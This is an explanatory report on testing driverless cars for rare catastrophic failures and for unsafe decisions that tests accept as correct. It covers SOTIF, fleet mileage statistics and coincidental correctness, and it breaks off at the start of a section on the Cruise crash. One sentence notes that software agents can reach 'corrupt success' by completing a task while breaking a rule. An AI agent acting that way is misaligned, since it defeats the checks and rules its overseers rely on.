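# Testing autonomous systems for rare disasters and for decisions that look correct but are unsafe

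## What correctness, safety and black swans mean for an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to achieve a goal, based on what it senses around it, without a person directing each step. Driverless cars, drones and software agents are examples. In *Testing of Autonomous Systems*, Helle, Schamai and Strobel (2016) distinguish these from automatic systems, which follow a programmer's instructions exactly and make no choices of their own.

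That freedom of choice makes testing hard. Developers cannot list in advance everything the system will do, so they test it in selected situations and infer how it will behave in others. A system can pass all of these tests and still cause an accident, either because it meets a rare, dangerous situation that nobody thought to test or because it makes a decision that is correct by the test's criteria but unsafe. A few terms from safety engineering, illustrated here with a driverless car, make both kinds of failure easier to describe.

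### From sensor to brake

A driverless taxi on a city street has cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Software uses their data to build a model of the surroundings, including lanes, cyclists and traffic lights. Other software uses the model to choose a course of action, and a last stage turns that choice into steering, throttle and braking. The component that decides what the system does is called the controller, and in a real vehicle it usually has layers. Helle and colleagues describe a common design in which a fast loop keeps the vehicle stable, a slower one follows a prepared plan with its contingencies, and the slowest makes a new plan when the old one no longer fits.

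A monitor is a separate component that checks the controller or its inputs during operation and can raise an alarm or intervene. In the taxi, it might be a small program that computes the gap to the vehicle in front and brakes when the gap is too short, whatever the controller outputs.

Testers put the taxi through scenarios, each made up of starting conditions and a course of events. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) describes a scenario as a sequence of "scenes", snapshots of the road and everyone on it, linked by actions and events. One of its example events is a tree falling on the street 50 metres ahead. The rule for deciding whether the car passed is called the oracle. For the falling tree, an obvious oracle is that the car must stop without touching the trunk. The car would pass under this oracle even if it braked so hard that the van behind ran into it.

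A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as the taxi closing on the tree too fast to stop. According to ISO, a condition in the scenario first triggers a weakness in the system, and the vehicle then behaves hazardously. Injury results only if somebody is in the way and nobody regains control in time. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes for it. The braking could cause a crash if a lorry were close behind, but would be harmless on an empty road.

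The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the developers intend the system to work, for example on certain streets in daylight and without snow. ISO also includes conditions of the vehicle itself, such as its speed and the range of its sensors.

### Correct and safe

An output is correct if it matches a specification or a label, and safe if it leads to no unacceptable harm. This definition of safety allows for some risk because no vehicle on a public road is free of it. The car industry's standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and "unreasonable" means more than a society's moral ideas will tolerate. A tester can judge correctness by comparing the output with a document or an answer key, but judging safety requires looking at what happens next, and to whom. An output can therefore be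 correct without being safe, or safe without being correct, which gives four combinations of correct or incorrect with safe or unsafe.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The car stops at a red light, and the traffic behind has room to stop too. | The car cannot resolve a confusing situation, stops in its lane as specified, and blocks a fire engine. |
| **Incorrect** | The car takes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on an empty highway. | The car ignores the rear half of a long bus and drives into it. |

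The car in the bottom-left case harmed nobody, but a car that brakes for road signs will eventually do so with a lorry behind it. The table classifies one decision in its circumstances. The safety of the car as a whole depends on how often each set of circumstances comes up.

The two unsafe cases have counterparts on American roads. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists both the bus collision and repeated obstruction of emergency crews. It also mentions a driving system whose makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Each rolling stop was correct according to the program but violated traffic law. Whether an output is correct therefore depends on the standard someone chooses to judge it by.

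Traditional safety engineering for cars deals mostly with the bottom row. Its main standard, ISO 26262, addresses faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, that make the vehicle depart from its design. Koopman and Widen point out that this approach assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. The fire engine case falls outside this approach because nothing in the taxi malfunctioned.

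### Black swans

Europeans assumed all swans were white until travellers found black ones in Australia. Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, used the bird's name for events with three attributes. Nothing in past experience convincingly points to such an event, its impact is extreme, and afterwards people construct explanations that make it look predictable. Taleb adds in a footnote to the prologue that whether an event is a Black Swan depends on the observer. The attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, were one for the victims but not for the perpetrators.

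Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising given what someone knows or believes, and distinguishes three types. The first is unknown to everybody. The second is unknown to the analysts but known to someone else, as when the local fire brigade knows that an underpass floods and the taxi company does not. The third is an event that the analysts considered but judged so improbable that they did not believe it would occur.

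Machine-learning researchers use the term "black swan" more loosely. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) groups black swans with "tail risks", the unusual events at the far end of a distribution. It cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and erased a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. According to *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, the field still lacks a comprehensive definition. It argues that black swans can also arise in an unchanging world, because people misjudge how likely or how harmful something is, and disputes the usual view that they come from unpredictable changes in the world.

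For testing, it is more useful to define a black swan narrowly, as a rare failure with catastrophic consequences that the designers and testers did not anticipate. This definition leaves out Taleb's beneficial surprises and his criterion that people find explanations for the event in hindsight, and it specifies whose expectations count. Once a team has understood an accident and added it to the test suite, a repetition is a known hazard and no longer a black swan. Taleb harshly criticizes this way of learning. After the First World War, the French built a wall along the route of the previous German invasion, and the next invasion went around it. A test suite that grows by one scenario after each accident has much the same weakness.

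### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a car industry standard published in June 2022 as a companion to ISO 26262, deals with harm that vehicles do when nothing is broken. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers hazards that stem from gaps in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody provided for, or from limits of the technology, such as the range of a sensor.

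The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Following another car along a dry motorway would normally be known and safe. Driving into low sun that blinds the camera is unsafe, and any team that has studied cameras would know this, so it belongs in area 2, the known unsafe scenarios. Area 3 contains the unknown unsafe scenarios. The remaining region contains scenarios that the developers don't know of but the car would handle safely.

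According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), the standard requires developers to evaluate the risk in area 2 explicitly and reduce it to an acceptable level by changing the system. The scenarios in area 3 are by definition unknown and cannot be listed, so developers must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which uses the plain words "safe" and "unsafe" for the same grid, describes the explicit treatment of unknown and unsafe scenarios as the original part of the standard. It adds the condition that the system must keep a reasonable level of availability, meaning the ability to carry on with its task, since a taxi could otherwise avoid every unsafe scenario by never carrying passengers or leaving the garage.

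Black swans make up only part of area 3, which also contains unforeseen situations that are common or cause only minor damage. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose, which also depends on probability and severity. A team could shrink area 3 considerably by discovering hundreds of minor scenarios and still leave most of the danger in place. Aven's third type of black swan is hard to place on the grid, because a scenario that engineers wrote down and then dismissed as too improbable counts as "known" but will still surprise them if it happens.

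A team also can't easily measure how much of area 3 is left. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no method or metric for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist and how probable they are. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds that the term "hazardous event" can be read in two ways, and that the definitions of "hazardous behaviour" and "scenario" have related ambiguities, so two careful teams could draw the boundaries differently. Researchers have begun to generate unknown unsafe scenarios deliberately, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers this work.

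Any such grid helps only if developers recognise a hazardous scenario when they see one. If the oracle checks only that the taxi stopped short of the tree, the testers will classify the scenario as known and safe, and the grid will contain no record that a van hit the taxi from behind.

### Checking the reasoning first

Helle and colleagues, who worked at Airbus Group Innovations, the aircraft maker's research arm, argue that the usual ways of dealing with software faults fail for systems that learn. Engineers can prove that a design is free of faults, but a learning system's behaviour also depends on what it learns later. They can test for faults, but this assumes that the system will behave in the field as it did on the test bench. They can also build in ways to detect errors and recover from them, but this requires a formal statement of the required behaviour, and nobody has the full statement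 for an adaptive system at design time.

They advise engineers to "start by testing the correctness of the autonomy capability". Engineers decide how a conventional system should react to each situation, but an autonomous system decides for itself by applying rules, constraints and objectives to what it has learned and to the state of its surroundings. So engineers should first verify the component that does this reasoning. Once they are confident that it reasons correctly, they can use traditional testing to establish that the system can carry out its decisions. For the taxi, they would first verify that the controller chooses to brake when it should, and then use carmakers' existing methods to verify that the brakes stop the car.

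This division of labour is sensible because it puts the effort where autonomy adds something new, but it works only as far as the rules, constraints and objectives are complete. If none of them mentions fire engines, a controller that applies them flawlessly will still block one. Such gaps are to be expected because, as the paper concedes, nobody knows the full required behaviour at design time. The paper recommends runtime monitoring because a monitor can check a property in any context, including unknown ones, but someone still has to choose the right property to check.

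### A wider definition of safety

Koopman and Widen ask what an autonomous system must achieve before anyone may call it safe. They say the industry usually identifies hazards, analyses the risk of each, reduces any unreasonable risk, and then deems the vehicle safe. They consider this too narrow once the human driver is gone, because the driver had also been doing several other jobs.

Human drivers cope with an open world, where unforeseen hazards arise. ISO 21448 allows for new hazards to emerge after release, but it presumes that developers can find and treat enough hazards beforehand. Koopman and Widen doubt this when the danger comes from a great many individually rare events. Human drivers also decide when conditions are too bad to go on. A driverless car must detect for itself that it has left its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, and must respond acceptably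 when a sudden downpour forces it out. It must also take account of other traffic, because a taxi that stops in its lane to avoid a crash obstructs everyone behind it. Finally, drivers are bound by law and ethics, which can't be reduced to a sum of probabilities and severities.

In an invented example, a city has 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians. A new driving system halves total deaths to 50 but doubles pedestrian deaths to 40. Koopman and Widen, who pose the same case without the figures, expect many people to find this unacceptable. If safety is defined as minimising total harm, those people cannot explain their objection as a safety concern, because the system reduced total deaths.

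They propose to treat safety as meeting a set of constraints. One constraint will normally be to reduce overall risk. Others might limit the risk to a particular group, forbid a practice such as rolling through stop signs even if it prevented some rear-end collisions, or require the car to clear the lane whenever a fire engine approaches with its siren on. They widen "loss" to include harm to society at large as well as injury and damage, and "risk" to include patterns of loss. A system is acceptable when a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, shows that it meets all the constraints. It must continue to meet them for as long as the vehicle is in service.

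One could object that this only moves the difficulty, since overlooking a constraint is no better than overlooking a hazard. Koopman and Widen largely accept this. They consider it unreasonable to expect designers to assess every such risk before deployment, and rely on feedback from the field to reveal what is missing. Engineers could instead read the existing definitions more broadly, but Koopman and Widen argue that a company that mainly wants to comply has a strong incentive to choose the cheapest reading.

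The two papers are partly compatible. Engineers could write the safety constraints into the specification and then verify the controller's reasoning against it, as Helle and colleagues advise. But the specification will always lack constraints for some situations that occur on the road, and until engineers add them, a controller can be correct but unsafe.

### False correct decisions

In this report, a "false correct decision" is an unsafe decision that a test, metric or monitor accepts as correct. The phrase has no settled definition in the literature, and no established term exists for such decisions.

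The definition refers to what the check accepts, so it covers more than the top-right cell of the table. The taxi that blocks the fire engine makes a false correct decision that meets its specification. The check is correct to accept it, and the specification needs improving. The taxi that causes a rear-end collision in front of the fallen tree also makes a false correct decision, but it may have broken a good braking rule that the oracle did not include. In that case, the oracle needs improving.

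A false correct decision can be common. For example, a car may routinely stop in its lane when in doubt, and testers may have seen and approved this many times. A black swan can be an obvious error that any oracle would have caught if someone had run the scenario. The two can also coincide, when the car meets a situation that nobody foresaw and makes a catastrophic decision that its onboard monitor does not flag.

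## Why tests built from expected scenarios miss rare failures

Test planners list the situations they expect the system to meet, drawing on its operational design domain, accident records and their own experience, then run the system through them on a closed course or in simulation. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, objects that both methods test only "things you have thought of". Driving on public roads adds unplanned situations, but he considers it good mainly for finding the easy ones. He uses two imaginary cases to illustrate the situations that remain undiscovered.

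### Two cars with the same failure rate

An unsafe surprise is a situation that a car's developers did not foresee and that the car handles dangerously. Two hypothetical cars each meet one every million miles on average. The developers drive each car for a billion miles and fix every problem they see. The cars differ only in how many kinds of surprise they can meet.

The first car faces 100 kinds, and each turns up on average once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles, the developers see each kind about ten times. The chance that a particular kind never appears is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so they will almost certainly see all 100 and may be able to fix them all.

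The second car faces 100,000 kinds of surprise, and each turns up once per 100 billion miles. Together they still produce one surprise per million miles, and the developers again log about 1,000 surprises. But a given kind has only a 1% chance of appearing during the test, so nearly every surprise in the log is of a different kind, and about 99,000 kinds have not occurred. Fixing everything in the log removes 1% of the danger and raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

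The second car's surprises have a heavy tail, which means that many kinds of rare event together make up much of the total probability. A real car would probably face both common and rare kinds, so early fixes would bring fast progress, which would stall once only the rare kinds remained. Koopman summarizes this argument in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) and warns that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might therefore never reach acceptable safety.

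Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide, and he did not measure how many kinds of surprise occur on real roads. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some newer evidence of heavy tails in traffic. It found that a power law describes the random variation in how both people and autonomous vehicles drive. Under a power law, extreme values become rarer only slowly, so they occur much more often than under a bell curve. But this finding is about driving behaviour, not the number of kinds of surprise, so nobody can yet say which of the two cars a real one resembles more.

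The two cases also assume, optimistically, that every fix works. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman points to a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He suspects that the cause is "end-to-end" learning, where developers train one system to go from sensor data to driving, because it is hard to work out which new data would correct an unwanted behavior. He calls this speculation. A fix can also introduce a new fault. In *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) conclude that developers who rely on road testing alone should reset their count of test miles to zero after every fix.

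### The rule of three

Developers can also ignore the kinds and ask how often one terrible outcome, such as a death, occurs. Suppose it has not occurred yet. If the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile is p, and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is very close to e^(−pn). The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The largest p that still gives a clean record a 5% chance satisfies

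e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

After n miles without a particular event, testers can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3 per n miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 2025. To show that a driverless car is no worse than this, a company would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) obtained almost the same figure, 275 million, from the 2013 rate of 1.09, and calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Fox 32 Chicago (2026), in *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026*, gives a lower national rate of 1.02 for January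 to June 2026, which would raise the requirement to about 294 million miles.

Each death during testing raises the required mileage. Using the 2016 fatality rate, Koopman, Kane and Black require 255 million miles with no deaths, 403 million with one and 535 million with two. At the 2025 rate, one death would raise the requirement from 273 million to about 431 million miles.

Even a clean record of this length shows only that the car is probably no worse than the average human driver. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate must drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is better. If its death rate is only 5% lower, it must drive 215 billion miles. More frequent events require far fewer miles. A fleet needs 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it probably matches the human rate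 of reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash to show the same for reported crashes.

Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion about software long before driverless cars. *The infeasibility of experimental quantification of life-critical software reliability* considers systems such as aircraft controls, where a typical target is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single system. Butler and Finelli found that engineers cannot avoid such long tests by extrapolating from the falling failure rate during debugging. Running several separately written programs side by side and counting on them not to fail together doesn't solve the problem either, since nobody can show by experiment that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

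Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give a rule of thumb in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a system has run for t hours without failing and an observer has no other reason to trust it, it has only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. They accept that engineers have other reasons for trust, such as good design practice, but conclude that even all the evidence combined can't support claims of ultra-high reliability.

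### Estimating how much remains unseen

A team that keeps a log of surprises can estimate how many of the future ones will be new. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who worked together on breaking German codes in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is

probability that the next surprise is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / N,

where N is the number of surprises in the log and N₁ is the number of kinds that occur in it exactly once.

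This works because, if one surprise is removed from the log, its kind will be missing from the rest only if it occurred exactly once. N₁/N is therefore the share of logged surprises that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The next surprise will be compared with the full log, which has just one more entry, so its chance of being new is about N₁/N.

In Koopman's first case, the log holds about 1,000 surprises, and almost every kind appears several times. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is about 0.05, so the estimate is practically zero. In the second case, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of kinds that appear only once, so the estimate is 0.99. The developers could tell the cars apart well before the billionth mile, because after 100 million miles, with about 100 surprises in each log, the estimate would be about 0.37 for the first car and almost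 1 for the second.

The estimate assumes that each surprise is an independent draw from the same nominal distribution, meaning how often each situation occurs in ordinary operation. It also depends on how finely the team sorts its log. Sorting pedestrian incidents by coat colour, for example, would produce many more singletons than filing them all under "pedestrian". The estimate covers only the probability of unseen events, not their harm, so even if that probability is small, the worst event could be among them.

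Surprises in a fleet are often not independent. Koopman, Kane and Black list clock changes, blizzards, floods, Halloween costumes and coordinated hacking among the events that can affect many vehicles at once. Suppose a flood strands 1,000 cars of the second type in one afternoon, and each car logs a surprise. The log now holds 2,000 entries, of which about 990 are singletons, and the estimate drops from 0.99 to about 0.5. The developers would conclude that half of the unknown danger had gone, although they have learned about only one new kind of event. They can avoid this error by counting the flood once, if they notice that the entries have a common cause.

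Changes in the world are harder to correct for. If the company expands to a city with trams, logs from a city without them can't show how many tram-related surprises lie ahead. The same applies after a software update, because the new version may mishandle a situation that the old one handled well. Jin and Lee (2025) argue in *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* that any test against a fixed set of conditions becomes outdated, since new hazards can emerge faster than developers release fixes.

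### Test suites that stop finding bugs

Developers can simulate rare events as often as they like, but Koopman, Kane and Black point out that somebody still has to decide which events to simulate. Data from ordinary cars can replace some driverless test miles, but developers still need about as many miles in total to observe the rare events in the first place.

Repeating a suite doesn't help either. Developers run the simulated scenarios, fix what fails and run them again until everything passes. The remaining bugs are the ones that the suite can't detect. The software engineer Boris Beizer called this the "pesticide paradox", by analogy with insects that survive a pesticide. Some of these bugs may appear after only a slight change to a scenario that the system passes. A taxi that brakes correctly for a simulated tree 50 metres ahead could still fail to do so for one lying at an angle or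 half hidden by a bend.

Test planners who rely on records of human accidents can also miss hazards that people avoid without thinking. Koopman, Kane and Black describe an imaginary emergency braking system that works badly in tight curves. Human drivers habitually slow down there, so the accident data contain no sign of the problem. An autonomous car that takes the curve as fast as its tyres allow will expose it.

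Testing every combination of features quickly becomes unmanageable. Twenty features of a street scene with five possible values each give about 95 trillion combinations. Most are harmless, and the dangerous ones may look ordinary. Koopman gives the example of a pedestrian resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign. The car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent set of training data would include people, poles and signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they relate to each other.

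### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) explain in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* why the same scarcity also makes the controller harder to train. Dangerous situations are so rare, and involve so many variables, that most driving data contain almost no information about them.

Developers train a neural network on batches of examples. For each batch, they calculate the gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to improve its score, and average it over the examples. If one example in a million is dangerous, nearly every batch of a thousand will contain no dangerous examples, so its gradient will carry no information about danger.

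Liu and Feng compare two ways of computing the average. One uses every example, and the other sets the contribution of all ordinary examples to zero. Both give the right answer in the long run if the ordinary examples' contributions average to zero. But the variance of the first method is at least 10^r times that of the second, where r, the "rarity", is the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability of a dangerous example. If one example in a million is dangerous, r is 6 and the variance is at least a million times as large. The proof also assumes that an example's contribution is equally large whether or not it is dangerous, which Liu and Feng consider roughly true only at the start of training. They regard both assumptions as simplifications that are not strictly necessary in practice.

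Existing techniques for unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one, according to Liu and Feng, but safe driving situations often outnumber dangerous ones by more than a million to one. The imbalance grows as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous examples to learn from. A team that takes its training and test data from the same recordings can easily overlook missing situations, because a situation too rare to appear in one set will probably be absent from the other.

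Liu and Feng disagree with Koopman about whether the shape of the distribution, in particular a long tail, is essential to the problem. They say that it is not, and that rarity is. This is true of the rule of three, which requires the same mileage however many kinds of fatal crash there are. But the number of kinds matters a great deal to a team that hopes to make its car safe by fixing what it finds. Koopman's two cars have equally rare surprises overall but differ in how many kinds they face, and a billion miles of testing makes one almost perfect while leaving the other almost unchanged.

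### Dangers that people treat as impossible

Tests omit some dangers because people misjudged them. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee et al., 2024) formalizes this source of black swans using a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward or loss at each step. The paper uses three versions of the model: one for the real world, one for the world as people perceive it, and one for an agent's estimate of that perceived world, built from its data.

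In this model, an action in a given state is a black swan if people underestimate its loss by more than some large amount C and perceive it as impossible, even though it has a small but positive probability.

According to the main theorem, the agent's estimate converges on the perceived world as the agent collects more data. Under the theorem's conditions, however, the gap between the perceived world and the real one stays above a positive minimum, which grows with the size of the misjudgement and the probability of the black swans.

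Suppose the developers of a driverless taxi are sure that a certain underpass never floods, so they simulate it only when dry. A billion simulated miles will give them a very precise failure rate for a city where the underpass is always dry. Running more miles won't bring that figure closer to the real city's failure rate. They would need to simulate flooding, but they won't find a reason to do so in their results.

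Other theorems in the paper show that distorted perception does no harm in very simple settings. With a single decision, or with only two possible states, the best choice in the perceived world is also the best in the real one. With three states and two steps, the best choices can differ. Driving is far more complicated than this, so the theory allows many cases in which distorted perception leads to the wrong choice.

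The theorem applies when people dismiss a danger entirely, as with Aven's third type of black swan, but no experiment in the paper measures how often test teams do this. Lee and colleagues start from research on how people make risky choices, and in one of their examples people take a rare loss more seriously than the odds justify. Most people would pay 15 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is only 10.

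### What 300 million driverless miles can establish

Kalra and Paddock wrote when Google's test fleet had 55 cars and 1.3 million autonomous miles. One could now reply that large fleets supply the necessary miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It adds about 50 million every quarter, according to *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026). In October, the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, put the total above 300 million (Guandian New Media 观点新媒体, 2026).

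This is enough to measure the rate of common crashes. El Español reports that Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate amounts to roughly 180 injury crashes, which is enough to estimate it to within about 15%. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 841 more over the same distance. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

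The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group, found much the same when it compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving in four cities. ConsumerAffairs reports in *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* that Waymo's rate was 68% lower for crashes that a person would normally report to the police and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. The reduction in reportable crashes ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

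Jacobs notes some limits of the comparison in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes people who were drunk, tired or distracted. These differences may shrink Waymo's lead but are unlikely to erase such a large one.

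Waymo's fleet has only just driven far enough to make a conclusion about deaths possible. At the 2025 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. If Waymo had no deaths over that distance, the rule of three would put its death rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national figure. But *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. If that death counts, one death in 300 million miles gives an upper limit of about 1.6 per 100 million, well above the human rate. Whether the fleet has passed the test therefore depends on whether analysts count a death that the taxi probably did not cause. The national rate is also a rough comparison, since it includes rural roads and motorways, and Waymo's miles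 come mostly from city streets.

More miles will eventually show whether a fleet lowers the death rate. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet that halved the rate would need about 1.1 billion miles to show it, which Waymo would reach in about four years at its current pace. Showing a 20% improvement would take Waymo more than 50 years.

All these calculations treat the miles as one long test of one system. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) objects that every software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate the earlier experience. He adds that human crash rates vary so much with circumstances that companies can choose a flattering baseline. Waymo's injury rate has stayed low over years of updates, which is good evidence that a typical new version will also have a low injury rate. But the objection about updates is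 serious for rare failures, because a new version could contain a flaw that kills someone once every 100 million miles, and the company could easily replace that version before anyone discovered the flaw.

Testers also cannot tell from the miles driven how many kinds of surprise remain. Even Waymo has driven less than a third of the billion miles in Koopman's example, and a billion miles would reveal only 1% of the second car's surprises. As Koopman observes, a fleet also encounters more surprises as it grows and expands to more cities, so the number of incidents each year rises even if the rate per mile stays constant.

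### Recording surprises before they cause losses

Koopman, Kane and Black propose that companies monitor and report unusual situations aggressively, and respond to near misses before a similar situation causes a loss. Since most surprises end harmlessly, a company has a good chance of seeing a harmless case of each kind before a harmful one. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data showed no incident involving a Waymo at a freeway construction site in Phoenix, so the company seems to have acted before a crash, at least in that city.

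How well this works again depends on the tail. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and meets one surprise per million miles, and one surprise in 50 causes a loss. Without fixes, it will have four losses a year. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each turns up about twice a year. A company that fixes each kind when it first appears can expect about two losses in total before it has fixed them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each turns up about once in 500 years, and the company will go on having about four losses a year even if it fixes every kind it meets.

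The company can do better by fixing causes instead of individual situations. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Fixing that cause would prevent failures involving road workers, crossing guards and cyclists in yellow jackets, as well as the "child in yellow raincoat" an engineer might see first. If a few hundred causes lie behind the 100,000 kinds, the second car is much closer to the first than it seemed. The company could check this by sorting its log by cause and recomputing the Good-Turing estimate.

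Koopman, Kane and Black add that a company relying on this strategy must deal with surprises that affect many vehicles at once. They compare these to a "zero-day attack" in computer security, which exploits a flaw before the software's maker can fix it. A power cut like the San Francisco blackout can put much of a fleet in the same unfamiliar situation within minutes, too quickly for a log entry from the first car to help the others.

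## How a decision can look correct and be unsafe

False correct decisions, the unsafe ones that a check accepts, rarely appear in the records of surprises that a company learns from, because nobody has a reason to log anything when a test passes or a monitor raises no alarm. Finding them requires observing something the check leaves out, and what to observe depends on where the check goes wrong. Some checks test only whether the result is right, not how the system reached it. Others apply a specification that omits a hazard. A check can also evaluate vehicles one at a time when the harm comes from many of them doing the same thing.

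### Right for the wrong reason

Faulty software often produces correct results, which testers call coincidental correctness. Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, a short program that should return the median, or middle value, of three numbers x, y and z. When y is smaller than z, it works like this:

```
if x < y:        median = y
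else if x < z:   median = y    (wrong: should be x)
else:            median = z
```

A program meant to return the median of three numbers, x, y and z, has a faulty line that returns y when x is at least as large as y but smaller than z. The median in that case is x. For 2, 1 and 3, the program returns 1 instead of 2. For 3, 3 and 5, it runs the same line but correctly returns 3, because x and y are equal. A tester who wants every line to run at least once could choose 3, 3 and 5, see the test pass and miss the fault. With whole numbers from 1 to 5, 20 of the 125 possible inputs run the faulty line, and 10 of those give the right answer.

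A test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the program's internal state becomes wrong as a result, and the wrong state affects the output. With 3, 3 and 5, the state never becomes wrong. In other cases it does, but the error doesn't reach the output. Suppose a taxi's software calculates that an obstacle is 40 metres away when the true distance is 30. If the next step only checks whether the distance is below 50, the taxi will brake as it should and pass the test.

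Abou Assi and colleagues measured how often this happens in Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java programs together with the programs' tests. For each of 395 faults, they added code that reported whether a test ran the faulty part and whether the program's state then became wrong. Tests in which the state became wrong but the output was still right outnumbered failing tests by about 38 to 1. They were more common among tests that exercised large parts of a program, where the error typically passed through a longer chain of conditions and calculations. Any of these steps can give the same result for a wrong value as for the right one. The study did not include cars, but a trial of a whole car involves a very long chain from sensor to brake, so it could easily hide errors too.

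Koopman, Kane and Black raise the same problem for vehicles in *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019). A car that avoids a pedestrian may have detected the person and steered around them, missed the person and taken a clear path by chance, since some route planners choose partly at random, or reacted to something unrelated. A test oracle that checks only for collisions accepts all three cases. In the last two, the path was safe, but the controller's way of choosing paths will eventually cause the car to hit someone.

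Repeating a test can show that a system passed by luck. If a car that cannot detect the pedestrian picks one of four paths at random, and three of them are clear, it has a 75% chance of passing once but only about a 6% chance of passing ten times in a row. Repetition doesn't help if the system has over-fitted to the test, meaning it has learned to handle the test's scenarios and little else, because it will pass every time. Testers can vary the scenarios, but Koopman, Kane and Black warn that they must vary everything relevant. Moving the pedestrian around will show whether the car has learned a fixed layout, but not whether its perception software recognises only the one dummy the testers always use.

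To judge the decision, testers also need to know what the controller had detected when it chose the path. They could check the car's logs or rerun the scenario without the pedestrian. If the car still swerves in the same way, the pedestrian was not the reason. Logs are less useful when one large neural network drives the car, because they may contain no entry that clearly means "pedestrian". Koopman, Kane and Black leave open whether a full solution requires AI that can explain its decisions. Software agents pose a similar problem, called corrupt success, when they complete a task but break a rule on the way.

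### A specification that omits the hazard

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and filed a redacted version of Exponent's analysis with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024).

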